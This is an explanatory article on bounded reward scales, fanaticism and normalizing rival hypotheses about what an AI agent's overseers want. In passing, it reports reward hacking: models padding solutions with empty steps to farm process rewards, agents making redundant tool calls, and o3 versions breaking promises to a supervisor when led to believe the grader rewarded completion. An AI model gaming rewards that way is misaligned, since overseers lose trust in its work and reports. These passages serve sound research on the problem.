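# Bounded reward scales and uncertainty about what overseers want

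## An agent that is unsure what its overseers want

A bounded reward scale is a scale with a fixed top and bottom, usually 1 and 0, on which an AI agent scores the outcomes of its actions. One reason to use such a scale is that the agent may not know exactly what its overseers want. The overseers are the person or group whose preferences the agent should serve. The agent can hold several preference hypotheses, each a complete guess at what the overseers want, written as a function that scores outcomes. It gives each hypothesis a credence, which is the probability that the guess is right, and the credences add up to 1. To choose between options, it multiplies each hypothesis's score for an option by that hypothesis's credence, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. A very unlikely hypothesis can dominate the total if its scores are large enough, and a bounded scale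 limits how large they can get.

Much of the formal work on such agents uses the assistance game, a model in which a human and a robot share one reward function but only the human knows what it is. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates it after each human action. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, an assistant in the building game Minecraft that faces more than 10^400 possible goals, so it must give nearly all of them a tiny probability.

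Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant of this kind from language models. It reads the conversation, writes a small set of guesses at the user's intent in ordinary language, and weights each guess by how well it fits what the user has said. It then scores each candidate action under each guess and takes the weighted average. For a clarifying question, it simulates the answers the user might give, estimates how much better it could act afterwards, and subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and replying. It asks only if asking scores higher than acting. On a benchmark of household tasks, the assistant reached preference satisfaction rates of 56–59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. In the underlying model, the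 reward for reaching the user's goal never drops below zero, and the penalties are the same under every guess. So if an action would be catastrophic under one guess, the model can score it only as worthless under that guess.

Most language models have no explicit table of hypotheses, but beliefs about what other parties want can still affect their behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs a grader scores highly) without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty; the other set reversed the two. Both copies were then given a coding task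 that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when trained to believe that it rewarded honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time. In separate tests of coding style, which set the grader's preferences against those of users as well as leadership, the grader's influence also grew over training on average, though the evidence was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. The experiment shows that beliefs about preferences change what these models do, but not that the models multiply credences by scores. It also leaves open how a model treats a preference it considers very unlikely, because the documents presented each preference as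 fact.

### Reward, utility and expected value

Reward is the number an agent receives for what it does, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Utility is a number that measures how much someone prefers one outcome to another. A preference hypothesis assigns each outcome a score, which can be either a reward or a utility. The expected value of an option is the average of its possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

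The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected utility calculation with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with the umbrella 5, and staying dry without it 10. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than the 5 from taking it, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are still in the same order, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

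Choosing between actions therefore requires preferences over gambles as well as a ranking of outcomes. If a soaking has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5 and a dry walk without it 10, the walker finds carrying the umbrella as good as a 50% chance of a dry walk without it and a 50% chance of a soaking. The actual chance of a dry walk without it is only 40%, so the walker carries the umbrella. With utilities of 2, 4 and 8, the point of indifference falls to one third, and a 40% chance is high enough to leave the umbrella at home. Once someone has picked numbers for the best and worst outcomes, such indifference points determine every number in between.

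The preferences don't determine the two end numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility states that if preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and it is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a new function that represents the same preferences. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly describe the same temperatures with a different zero and a different size of degree.

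This freedom is harmless for a single hypothesis, because the choice of zero and unit doesn't change which option comes out best. It becomes a problem when utilities from different hypotheses are added together. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two people. It explains that a utility of 10 for Alice need not equal a utility of 10 for Bob, because Alice's preferences fix one scale, Bob's fix the other, and no preferences span both. The same is true of two guesses about what an overseer wants.

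### How an unlikely hypothesis takes over

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, met this difficulty when they trained agents that split their credence among several ethical theories. The obvious method is to train on a single combined reward,

R = C₁W₁ + C₂W₂ + …,

where each C is the credence in a theory and each W is the reward according to that theory. They point out that the result depends on the units. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes, and it gets undue weight without any change in its credence or content.

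Large numbers can also arise because a hypothesis holds that something matters enormously, even when its units were chosen carefully. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) describe a person who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a near-absolutist view about lying. On that view, nobody ought to lie unless the lie brings a benefit as great as saving 10^100 lives.

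Suppose the two views agree about the value of saving a life. A lie that saves N lives then scores N under utilitarianism and roughly N − 10^100 under the near-absolutist view. Weighted by credence, the total is N − 10^94. Even a lie that saved everyone on Earth would save only a little under 10^10 lives, far too few to make the total positive. A view with a one-in-a-million chance of being right therefore determines almost every choice about lying to save lives, though it doesn't affect choices that don't involve lying. Even if greater confidence in utilitarianism reduced the credence in the near-absolutist view to one in 10^50, the rule against lying would still weigh as much as 10^50 lives.

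Uncertainty about facts leads to the same arithmetic in a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars from an AI and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of simulated people if it refuses. In Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The victim thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep the promise, which makes the expected gain nearly 100 happy days, so the victim hands over the wallet.

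The general pattern is called fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* defines a fanatical rule as one that prefers an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough payoff to any certain finite good. Philosophers dispute whether this preference is a mistake.

### The archive

For example, an agent tidying an archive can delete a batch of old files, ask the overseers first, or leave the files where they are. It has two hypotheses about what the overseers prefer.

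The agent has credence 0.999 in hypothesis 1, under which the overseers consider the files clutter and want them deleted. Deleting the files scores 1 and leaving them scores 0. Asking scores 0.9, because the overseers would say yes but find the question a minor nuisance. The agent has credence 0.001 in hypothesis 2, under which the overseers regard the files as irreplaceable. Deleting them then scores −1,000,000. Asking and leaving the files both score 0, because the overseers would say no if asked, so the files would survive either way.

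| | Delete | Ask first | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 (credence 0.999) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 (credence 0.001), unbounded | −1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| **Weighted total, unbounded** | **−999.001** | **0.8991** | **0** |
| Hypothesis 2, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total, rescaled** | **0.999** | **0.9001** | **0.001** |

Without a bound, hypothesis 2 brings the score for deleting down to about −999, so the agent asks. If the rewards under hypothesis 2 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, deleting scores 0.999 and asking scores 0.9001, so the agent deletes the files, which is the best action under hypothesis 1.

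The influence of a hypothesis is how much including it changes the difference in expected score between two options. When the agent compares deleting with asking, hypothesis 1 contributes 0.999 × 0.1, or about 0.1, in favour of deleting. With unbounded scores, hypothesis 2 contributes 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 against deleting, about ten thousand times as much as hypothesis 1. After rescaling, it contributes 0.001 against deleting, about a hundredth as much as hypothesis 1.

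Evidence does little to help the unbounded agent. Suppose it studies the overseers' past instructions and cuts its credence in hypothesis 2 from one in a thousand to one in a million. The expected loss from deleting is still about 1, ten times the nuisance of asking, so the agent still asks. It would delete only if its credence fell below about one in ten million. If the loss under the hypothesis were a billion, the threshold would be one in ten billion.

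The rescaling divided hypothesis 2's scores by a million and added 1. This is a positive affine transformation, so the new scores express the same preferences as the old ones, and an agent certain of hypothesis 2 would behave identically with either set. The rescaling changed only how much a difference in score under one hypothesis counts against a difference under the other. Normalization methods set this ratio by putting rival hypotheses on a common scale.

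Uncertainty alone does not make an agent cautious. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) note in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent with no way to learn more about its reward function behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible reward functions. The robot in their game can learn more, and it may act at once, announce its plan and wait for a human's decision, or switch itself off. If the human reliably stops harmful plans and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or harmful. Waiting carries no penalty in that game, but in the archive the penalty for asking a question is a tenth of the task's value. After rescaling, that penalty outweighs the value of everything the agent might learn by asking.

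### Two kinds of damage

Whether the bound improved the decision depends on which hypothesis is true. Damage here means loss measured by the overseers' real preferences, which can differ widely from loss measured on the agent's scale.

An agent can do damage by acting on an extreme hypothesis that is false. If hypothesis 1 is true, the unbounded agent has asked its overseers a needless question and loses 0.1. The loss is that small only because the agent could ask. If it couldn't reach its overseers, it would leave the files alone and lose the whole value of the task. Extreme hypotheses can also favour drastic action. Suppose the files should be kept under the likely hypothesis, but a very unlikely one gives deletion a score of +1,000,000, and nobody is available to ask. The agent would then delete files that, by its own estimate, the overseers almost certainly want.

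Rescaling causes the opposite harm when an extreme hypothesis is true. If hypothesis 2 is right, the rescaled agent deletes something the overseers consider irreplaceable, and a loss of a million on the original scale counts as only 1 on the new one.

Which risk is worse depends on whether the figure of a million means anything. If it is taken at face value, the expected loss is about 0.1 from asking when hypothesis 1 is true and 1,000 from deleting when hypothesis 2 is true. In that case the unbounded agent was right, and the bound discarded the one fact that mattered. If the million is instead an accident of units, like the micro-utils, the comparison is meaningless and the bound removed noise. The credences cannot settle this, because they measure how likely each hypothesis is, not how its unit compares with another's.

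Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord put the objection to muting in terms of fairness. Theories, unlike people, have no claim to equal treatment, and some may simply involve higher stakes than others. Part of their answer is that, even if a true comparison exists, a decision-maker might have practical reasons to prefer adjusted scales, so that high-stakes theories do not get too much influence. The three report that they disagree among themselves about whether equal influence has any bearing on how theories really compare.

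It also matters whether a mistake can be corrected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could correct the assistant after it acted, asking first often brought no benefit over acting at once. Similarly, if an agent only moved the old files to another folder, the overseers could move them back, so muting hypothesis 2 would do them little harm. They could not undo a permanent deletion, so they would suffer the full loss if the muted hypothesis was true.

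## How much influence a bounded scale leaves an unlikely hypothesis

If every preference hypothesis scores every option between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with credence p can shift the difference in total score between two options by at most p. This is because its own scores for them differ by at most 1, and the agent multiplies that difference by p. In the archive example, the hypothesis that the files are irreplaceable has credence 0.001, so it can shift the comparison between deleting and asking by at most 0.001, however terrible a deletion would be if the hypothesis were true.

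This also caps what the other hypotheses can lose. Let A be the option the agent would choose if it ignored the unlikely hypothesis, and B the option it chooses once it takes the hypothesis into account. Let R(A) and R(B) be the average scores of the two options under the remaining hypotheses, and u(A) and u(B) their scores under the unlikely one. The remaining hypotheses hold credence 1 − p, so the total for A is (1 − p)R(A) + p·u(A), and the total for B has the same form. The agent chooses B only if B's total is at least as high, which means that

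(1 − p)(R(A) − R(B)) ≤ p(u(B) − u(A)).

The difference u(B) − u(A) is at most 1, so dividing by 1 − p gives

R(A) − R(B) ≤ p/(1 − p).

If an unlikely hypothesis with probability p changes the choice, the new choice scores at most p/(1 − p) lower than the old one, on average, under the remaining hypotheses. This cap is about 0.001 for p = 0.001 and about 0.11 for p = 0.1. At p = 0.5 it reaches 1, the full width of the scale, and no longer limits the loss. On a scale of a different width, the cap is p/(1 − p) times that width.

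Hutter proved a result of the same form in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, for agents that do not know which environment they are in. Such an agent gives each possible environment a weight and follows the policy, or rule for acting, with the highest weighted sum of expected rewards. If another policy does worse in only one environment, its gain in any other environment is at most that loss multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. If the environment with the loss has weight p, the other has weight 1 − p, and the loss is at most 1, the limit is again p/(1 − p). The proof requires only that the agent maximize a weighted sum, so it also applies to preference hypotheses.

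The cap limits the average loss across the remaining hypotheses, but the loss under a single one can be much larger. Suppose two hypotheses each have credence 0.4995. Option A scores 1 and option B scores 0 under the first, and the scores are reversed under the second. The two options then have equal average scores, so a third hypothesis with credence 0.001 breaks the tie. Whichever option is chosen, the loss under one of the first two hypotheses is the full 1.

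### When the choice cannot change

By the same inequality, an unlikely hypothesis with probability p cannot change the choice if the option with the highest average reward under the remaining hypotheses beats every alternative by more than p/(1 − p). In the archive example, deleting scores 0.1 higher than asking under hypothesis 1, about a hundred times the required margin, so the agent deletes the files.

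The condition fails if the burden of asking becomes small enough. Suppose the overseers can answer with one click and hardly mind the question, so that asking scores 0.9995 under hypothesis 1. Deleting still totals 0.999, but asking now totals 0.999 × 0.9995 + 0.001 × 1, or about 0.9995, so the agent asks. Deleting's margin over asking under hypothesis 1 has shrunk to 0.0005, which is less than 0.001.

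The limit on the loss still holds, since the loss under hypothesis 1 is only 0.0005. The trade looks sensible here, because the agent accepts a trivial nuisance to protect files that might be irreplaceable. But the arithmetic would be the same if the best action under the unlikely hypothesis were a drastic step that scored 0.9995 under hypothesis 1. The overseers' safety would then depend on the accuracy of that score. If hypothesis 1 leaves out something they care about, a loss of 0.0005 on its scale can be a large loss to them. Differences this small are also common when several options score close to 1.

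### What has to be bounded

The guarantee holds only if the agent bounds each hypothesis's scores before adding them up. Capping the totals afterwards can create ties between options but can't reverse their order. In the archive example, the unbounded totals were about −999 for deleting, 0.8991 for asking and 0 for leaving the files. If the agent raises negative totals to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1, deleting and leaving tie at 0, and asking still has the highest total.

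An example from moral philosophy shows the difference the order makes. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, considers an agent with credence 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in an extreme one. Each theory scores two options by the strength of the moral reasons for them. Baker then applies the function 100 × tanh(x/100) to every score, which barely changes small numbers but levels off at 100 and −100.

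| | Moderate theory | Extreme theory | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1, original scores | 10 | 5 | 10.00 |
| Option 2, original scores | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15.00 |
| Option 1, bounded scores | 9.97 | 5.00 | 9.97 |
| Option 2, bounded scores | 5.00 | 100 | 5.00 |

The agent takes option 2 with the original scores, because the extreme theory determines the result, but takes option 1 with bounded scores. If the agent instead applied the bounding function to the original totals of 10 and 15, it would get 9.97 and 14.89 and still take option 2.

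Every hypothesis needs a bound, because a single unbounded one makes the whole sum unbounded. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove this from three assumptions about a person who is unsure which theory of value is true. The first two are that each theory ranks gambles by expected utility and that the person does too. The third is the Pareto condition. If A is at least as good as B according to every theory, the person ranks A at least as high as B, and if A is also strictly better according to at least one theory, the person prefers A.

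A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, originally about a planner who combines the preferences of many people, then fixes the form of the person's utility function:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions of the theories and every weight α is positive. If one of these functions has no upper limit, multiplying it by a positive weight does not give it one, so u has no upper limit either. The person is then fanatical, however little weight the unbounded theory has. Suppose the unbounded theory has a weight of one in a trillion, and the other theories together never shift the total by more than 1. A gain of slightly more than a trillion under the unbounded theory still outweighs them all.

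Beckstead and Thomas caution that the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the probabilities in a gamble do not depend on which theory is true. They also set aside unusual cases in which opposing theories cancel each other out.

This problem did not seem to arise in the archive example because hypothesis 2 gave finite scores to only three options, so rescaling could fit them between 0 and 1 without changing any preference. No fixed rescaling can do this for an unbounded hypothesis, so the designer has to cap its scores or compress them nonlinearly, which changes its preferences over gambles. Suppose a hypothesis assigns a score of 1 to every rescued file, without limit. It ranks a 50% chance of rescuing 10,000 files above the certain rescue of 1,000, since the gamble is worth 5,000. If the designer caps the score at 1,000, the gamble is worth only 500 and the ranking reverses. If the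 other hypotheses rank the two options equally, the agent now chooses the certain rescue even though the only hypothesis that distinguishes between them ranks the gamble higher, which violates the Pareto assumption.

Baker draws a similar conclusion about moral theories. A version of consequentialism whose scores level off is a rival to the unbounded version, and someone unsure which is right still has some credence in the unbounded one. The designer of an AI agent has more freedom than a moral philosopher, because the designer can refuse to give the agent an unbounded scoring function. But then, if the overseers' real preferences are unbounded, none of the agent's hypotheses will describe them correctly.

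Another option is to give up the weighted sum. Beckstead and Thomas mention My Favourite Theory, a rule under which a person follows only the theory in which they have the highest credence. This removes the influence of unlikely hypotheses altogether, whereas a bound only limits it. An agent following this rule in the archive would delete the files without asking even if its credence that they were irreplaceable rose to 0.49. A designer can instead keep the sum but refit the scores to the 0-to-1 scale for each set of options, so that the weights differ between decisions. Harsanyi's theorem then does not apply, because no single utility function describes all the agent's choices.

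### Uncertainty about the bound

Baker also objects that an agent that takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether a bound is appropriate, and how high it should be. In the example above, the unbounded rule puts option 2 ahead by 5, and the bounded rule puts option 1 ahead by 4.97. Suppose the agent has credence 0.01 in the unbounded rule and 0.99 in the bounded rule, and averages over the two rules as well. Option 1's weighted lead is 0.99 × 4.97, or about 4.92, and option 2's is 0.01 × 5, or 0.05, so option 1 wins. But if the extreme theory's score for option 2 rises from 1 million to 50 million, the unbounded rule puts option 2 ahead by 495. Weighted by 0.01, that lead is 4.95, so option 2 narrowly wins even though the agent still has credence 0.99 in the bounded rule.

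Baker argues that a defender of the bound needs a reason to disregard the unbounded rule when far more seems to be at stake if that rule is right. Baker does not conclude that the agent should take option 2, because there is no accepted theory of how to choose between decision rules.

An agent could instead be certain that a bound exists but unsure of its height. Its total score then stays bounded if multiplying each possible bound by the agent's credence in it gives products with a finite sum. Suppose the agent gives credence 1/2 to a bound of 1, 1/4 to a bound of 10, 1/8 to a bound of 100, and so on. The products are 0.5, 2.5, 12.5 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the credence instead starts at 0.95 and falls by a factor of 20 each time the bound rises by a factor of 10, the products are 0.95, 0.475, 0.2375 and so on, and they add up to 1.9.

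An agent has little basis for lowering its credence that steeply as the stakes rise. Baker discusses "amplifications", copies of a moral theory with all the stakes multiplied by a constant. A theory and its amplifications recommend the same actions for the same reasons and are about equally simple, so ordinary evidence hardly distinguishes them.

A fixed 0-to-1 scale for each hypothesis avoids the problem, provided the designer builds the scale into the decision rule and doesn't leave the agent uncertain about it. Rescaling turns a hypothesis and all its amplified copies into the same function, so their combined influence is limited by their combined credence. But the agent also ignores good evidence that the stakes are higher under one hypothesis. If the overseers told the agent that losing the files would be a thousand times worse than it had assumed, the rescaled scores for the three options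 would barely change.

### Many small hypotheses

The limit of p/(1 − p) applies to a single hypothesis. When several unlikely hypotheses favour the same option, p must be the sum of their credences. Hutter's theorem covers groups in the same way, because it compares total weighted gains with total weighted losses.

| Agreeing hypotheses with credence 0.001 each | Combined credence | Most the rest can lose on average |
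|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 91 | 0.091 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the original archive example, where asking scores 0.9 under hypothesis 1, it takes 91 such hypotheses to make the agent ask. With 200 of them, hypothesis 1 has credence 0.8, so deleting totals 0.8 and asking totals 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2, or 0.92. The reasons for keeping the files may differ between hypotheses, such as a lawsuit, a tax audit or sentimental value, as long as the hypotheses score the options similarly. If half of them strongly favoured deleting instead, their influences would largely cancel.

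This is reasonable if the agent really has a 20% chance of destroying something irreplaceable, but misleading if the 20% comes from how the agent built its list. For example, an agent that gives every objection it can think of a minimum credence of 0.001 could rule out almost any action by listing more objections. A bounded scale does not prevent this, because the error is in the credences. The problem is hard to avoid for an assistant like AssistanceZero, which considers so many possible goals that nearly every one is negligible by itself. Its choice depends on the total credence it gives to large groups of similar goals.

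### Rewards that add up over time

So far each option has had a single score, but reinforcement learning agents often collect a reward at every step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the total over H steps can be anything from 0 to H. *Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bounds in Reinforcement Learning without Domain Knowledge* (2019) contrasts this common assumption with another common but much stronger one, that the total itself is bounded.

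When a task has no fixed end, agents usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. A constant reward of r per step then adds up to r/(1 − γ), which *Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) uses to work out the range of possible values. With a reward of 1 per step, the total is 100 when γ is 0.99 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999.

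A hypothesis with credence p can therefore have an influence of up to p/(1 − γ). Suppose a likely hypothesis, with credence 0.98, gives a reward of 1 once, for finishing a task. An unlikely one, with credence 0.02, gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the agent does something else. At a discount factor of 0.99, finishing the task is worth 0.98, and the alternative is worth 0.02 × 100 = 2 over unlimited time. The alternative overtakes the task after 67 steps. With unlimited time, the alternative would be worth more than the task if the unlikely hypothesis had any credence above about 1%.

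*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) multiplies the discounted sum by 1 − γ, which brings every total back between 0 and 1. The limit of p/(1 − p) then applies again, but the agent makes the same choice as before because both totals shrink by a factor of 100. Finishing the task is now worth 0.0098 and the alternative 0.02. Hutter likewise points out that dividing by the sum of the discount weights leaves the chosen policy unchanged. Under the likely hypothesis, the agent's choice loses 0.01, which is well under the cap of about 0.02 but is all the agent could have gained. To limit the unlikely hypothesis's influence, the agent must rescale each hypothesis's total separately, so that finishing the task scores 1 under the likely hypothesis and the endless stream of rewards scores 1 under the unlikely one. Finishing the task is then worth 0.98 and the alternative 0.02.

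*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a language model exploited accumulating rewards. The small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems with a reward for a correct final answer, plus a score for each reasoning step from a process reward model, a network that judges whether individual steps are correct. The language model learned to pad its solutions with empty steps. In one solution, steps such as "ready" and "nothing" scored only 0.12 and 0.13 each, but the total return reached 146.42, far more than a correct answer could add. Training with the step scores gave lower accuracy than training on correct answers alone. Although the two rewards were not rival guesses about what an overseer wanted, the training added them up in the same way, and the step scores outweighed the reward for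 a correct answer.

Recent work on agents reports similar problems. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a computer terminal, warns that a reward for each passed test can encourage them to prolong their runs to pass more tests. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers with one reward for the finished edit and another for each turn. When they kept the weight of the per-turn reward fixed, that reward kept rising while the agent made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks. Reducing the weight to zero partway through training gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on the finished edit alone. They normalized the scores for each turn across attempts and did not add them up over a run, so accumulation cannot fully explain the problem.

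One way to limit the total reward is to keep the reward per step very small. *Reasoning without Regret* (2025) derives an upper limit intended to stop an agent from looping forever in a rewarded state, and suggests adjusting that limit during training. If reaching the goal at once gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, looping is less attractive only when the reward per step is below 0.01.

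Gao and colleagues changed the step scores in two ways. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so an extra step can never raise the total. Their Delta method uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The intermediate scores cancel when summed, so the total stays bounded however many steps the model adds. Both methods made training more stable across several models and reward models.

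*SWE-MILE* (2026) applies rewards based on differences to software engineering agents. An agent gains nothing by rereading files it has already seen in full, and if it breaks working code, it receives a penalty before it can receive any reward for the repair. But the method also clips large single-step changes in test results, which can weaken the cancellation between losses and later gains. If a drop of 0.5 in one step counted as only 0.2, and the agent then regained the 0.5 in small steps, it would have a net gain of 0.3.

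Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, valued a response by its lowest step reward instead of the sum of its step rewards. This keeps the range of values equal to the range of a single reward, however long the response is. With summed rewards, their models learned to write preliminary thinking without solving the problem, and training collapsed almost at once. With the minimum, models trained on step scores performed about as well as models trained on checked answers and needed only 30% as many training steps. Some models still gamed the step scores by giving responses with only one step or none.

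A limit on total reward can also guarantee that an agent with a high average return completes the main task in most of its runs. In *ViStep-RL* (2026), a method for training agents that work from visual input, a run earns at most 1, and an unfinished run earns at most 1 − α, where α is a fixed amount reserved for completion. If the average return is E, the agent finishes at least a fraction 1 − (1 − E)/α of its runs. For example, if α is 0.2 and the average return is 0.98, it finishes at least 90% of them.

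The effect of mistaken credences can also grow over time. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (2021) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random according to its current credences and takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. The reward it loses by starting with the wrong credences is at most 2H² × D × B, where H is the number of steps, D is the share of credence it has misplaced, and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. If the agent gives credence 0.001 to a hypothesis that deserves none, and B is 1, the limit is 0.2 over 10 steps, 20 over 100 steps, and 500 over 500 steps. A loss of 500 over 500 steps is as much as the agent could lose by choosing the worst action every time.

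## Putting rival hypotheses on one scale

Even when a reward scale is fixed from 0 to 1, the designer has to decide which outcomes score 0 and which score 1. In the archive example, under the hypothesis that the files are irreplaceable, deleting them scored 0 and keeping them scored 1. The designer could instead have given 0 to a fire that destroyed the building, which under the same hypothesis might be a hundred times worse than losing the files. Deleting them would then score 0.99 and keeping them 1. Both versions stay between 0 and 1 and express the same preferences, but in the second the hypothesis has only a hundredth as much influence on whether the agent deletes the files.

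A bound therefore limits a hypothesis's influence only in the units the designer has already chosen for it. The same issue arises in comparing the strength of two people's preferences. In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that no comparison is possible if the scales are unbounded, because every option is then infinitely far from the top and the bottom for both people. If the scales are bounded, one can line up their tops and bottoms, which Hausman thought was the only way to compare strengths of preference. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects that claim, since one can just as well line up the averages or the spreads, and the choice of method can change the decision.

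### Range, variance and max-mean normalization

Let u(a) be the score of option a under one hypothesis, and let u_min, u_max and u_mean be the lowest, highest and average scores on the agent's list of options. Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, replaces each score with

v(a) = (u(a) − u_min) / (u_max − u_min).

The worst option then scores 0 and the best scores 1. Variance normalization uses

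v(a) = (u(a) − u_mean) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Max-mean normalization sets the distance from the average option to the best one at 1:

v(a) = (u(a) − u_mean) / (u_max − u_mean).

If a hypothesis scores every option equally, all three formulas divide by zero, but the agent can leave it out because it doesn't affect the choice.

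*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets two of these units. The range is the most that someone with the given preferences would pay to take control from an enemy who always picks the worst option. The distance from mean to maximum is the most they would pay to take control from someone who picks at random. Variance can't be interpreted this way because it depends on squared scores.

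To apply the formulas, suppose the agent in the archive has two new hypotheses. It gives credence 0.8 to the tidiness hypothesis, under which the overseers want the old files gone, don't much mind being asked a question, and would be very unhappy if the agent wiped the whole archive. It gives credence 0.2 to the permission hypothesis, under which they care only that the agent erases nothing without permission, and every violation is equally bad.

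| | Delete old files | Ask first | Leave everything | Wipe the archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness, original scores | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Permission, original scores | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tidiness, range-normalized | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Permission, range-normalized | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Weighted total, range** | **0.80** | **0.84** | **0.68** | **0** |
| Tidiness, variance-normalized | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0 | −1.60 |
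| Permission, variance-normalized | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **Weighted total, variance** | **0.66** | **0.63** | **0.20** | **−1.48** |

The agent asks first under range normalization and deletes the files under variance normalization. Max-mean normalization ties the two options exactly. The credences and preferences are the same in all three cases.

The three normalization methods give similar thresholds here. The agent deletes the files if its credence in the tidiness hypothesis exceeds 83% under range normalization, 80% under max-mean and 79% under variance. The gap between thresholds can become very large when the agent has more options.

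### Equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord judge these methods by a principle they call equal say, which requires that theories with equal credence have equal influence over decisions. Their motivating example compares total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. One could put the two theories on a common scale by assuming that they agree about worlds with a single inhabitant. In a world of billions, the total view would then dominate almost every decision that affects population size, even for someone who considered it much less likely. If one assumed instead that they agree about worlds with 10^100 inhabitants, the average view would dominate. Neither assumption is better justified than the other.

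Max-mean normalization fails the principle because it treats a hypothesis and its mirror image differently. Suppose that under one hypothesis three options score 10 and the fourth scores 0, while under another three score 0 and the fourth scores 10. The gap of 10 becomes 4 units under the first and 1.33 under the second, so the hypothesis with one terrible option gets three times the influence of the one with one wonderful option. This asymmetry comes from the formula, not from evidence about the overseers, though a designer who worries mainly about disasters might welcome it.

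Their case against range normalization concerns Sophie, who has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family only by lying. The absolutist view has only two levels of value, so the difference between lying and not lying spans the whole scale. Under the utilitarian view, if each person saved is worth one happy life, saving a family of four is worth 4 parts in 20 billion of the scale. Range normalization therefore implies that Sophie should not lie, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

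The cap of p/(1 − p) from the previous section holds throughout this example, so Sophie's 1% credence in absolutism can make her give up at most about 0.01 on the utilitarian scale. But that scale spans 20 billion lives, so 0.01 of it is 200 million lives.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a more formal argument, which treats each theory's scores as a point in space with one coordinate per option. If there are two options and a theory scores them −4 and 1, its point is (−4, 1). Theories that score every option equally lie on the diagonal and have no influence on any choice. A theory's influence is then its distance from the diagonal, which is 3.5 for (−4, 1) and 0.7 for (3, 4). For any fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so giving every theory the same distance amounts to variance normalization.

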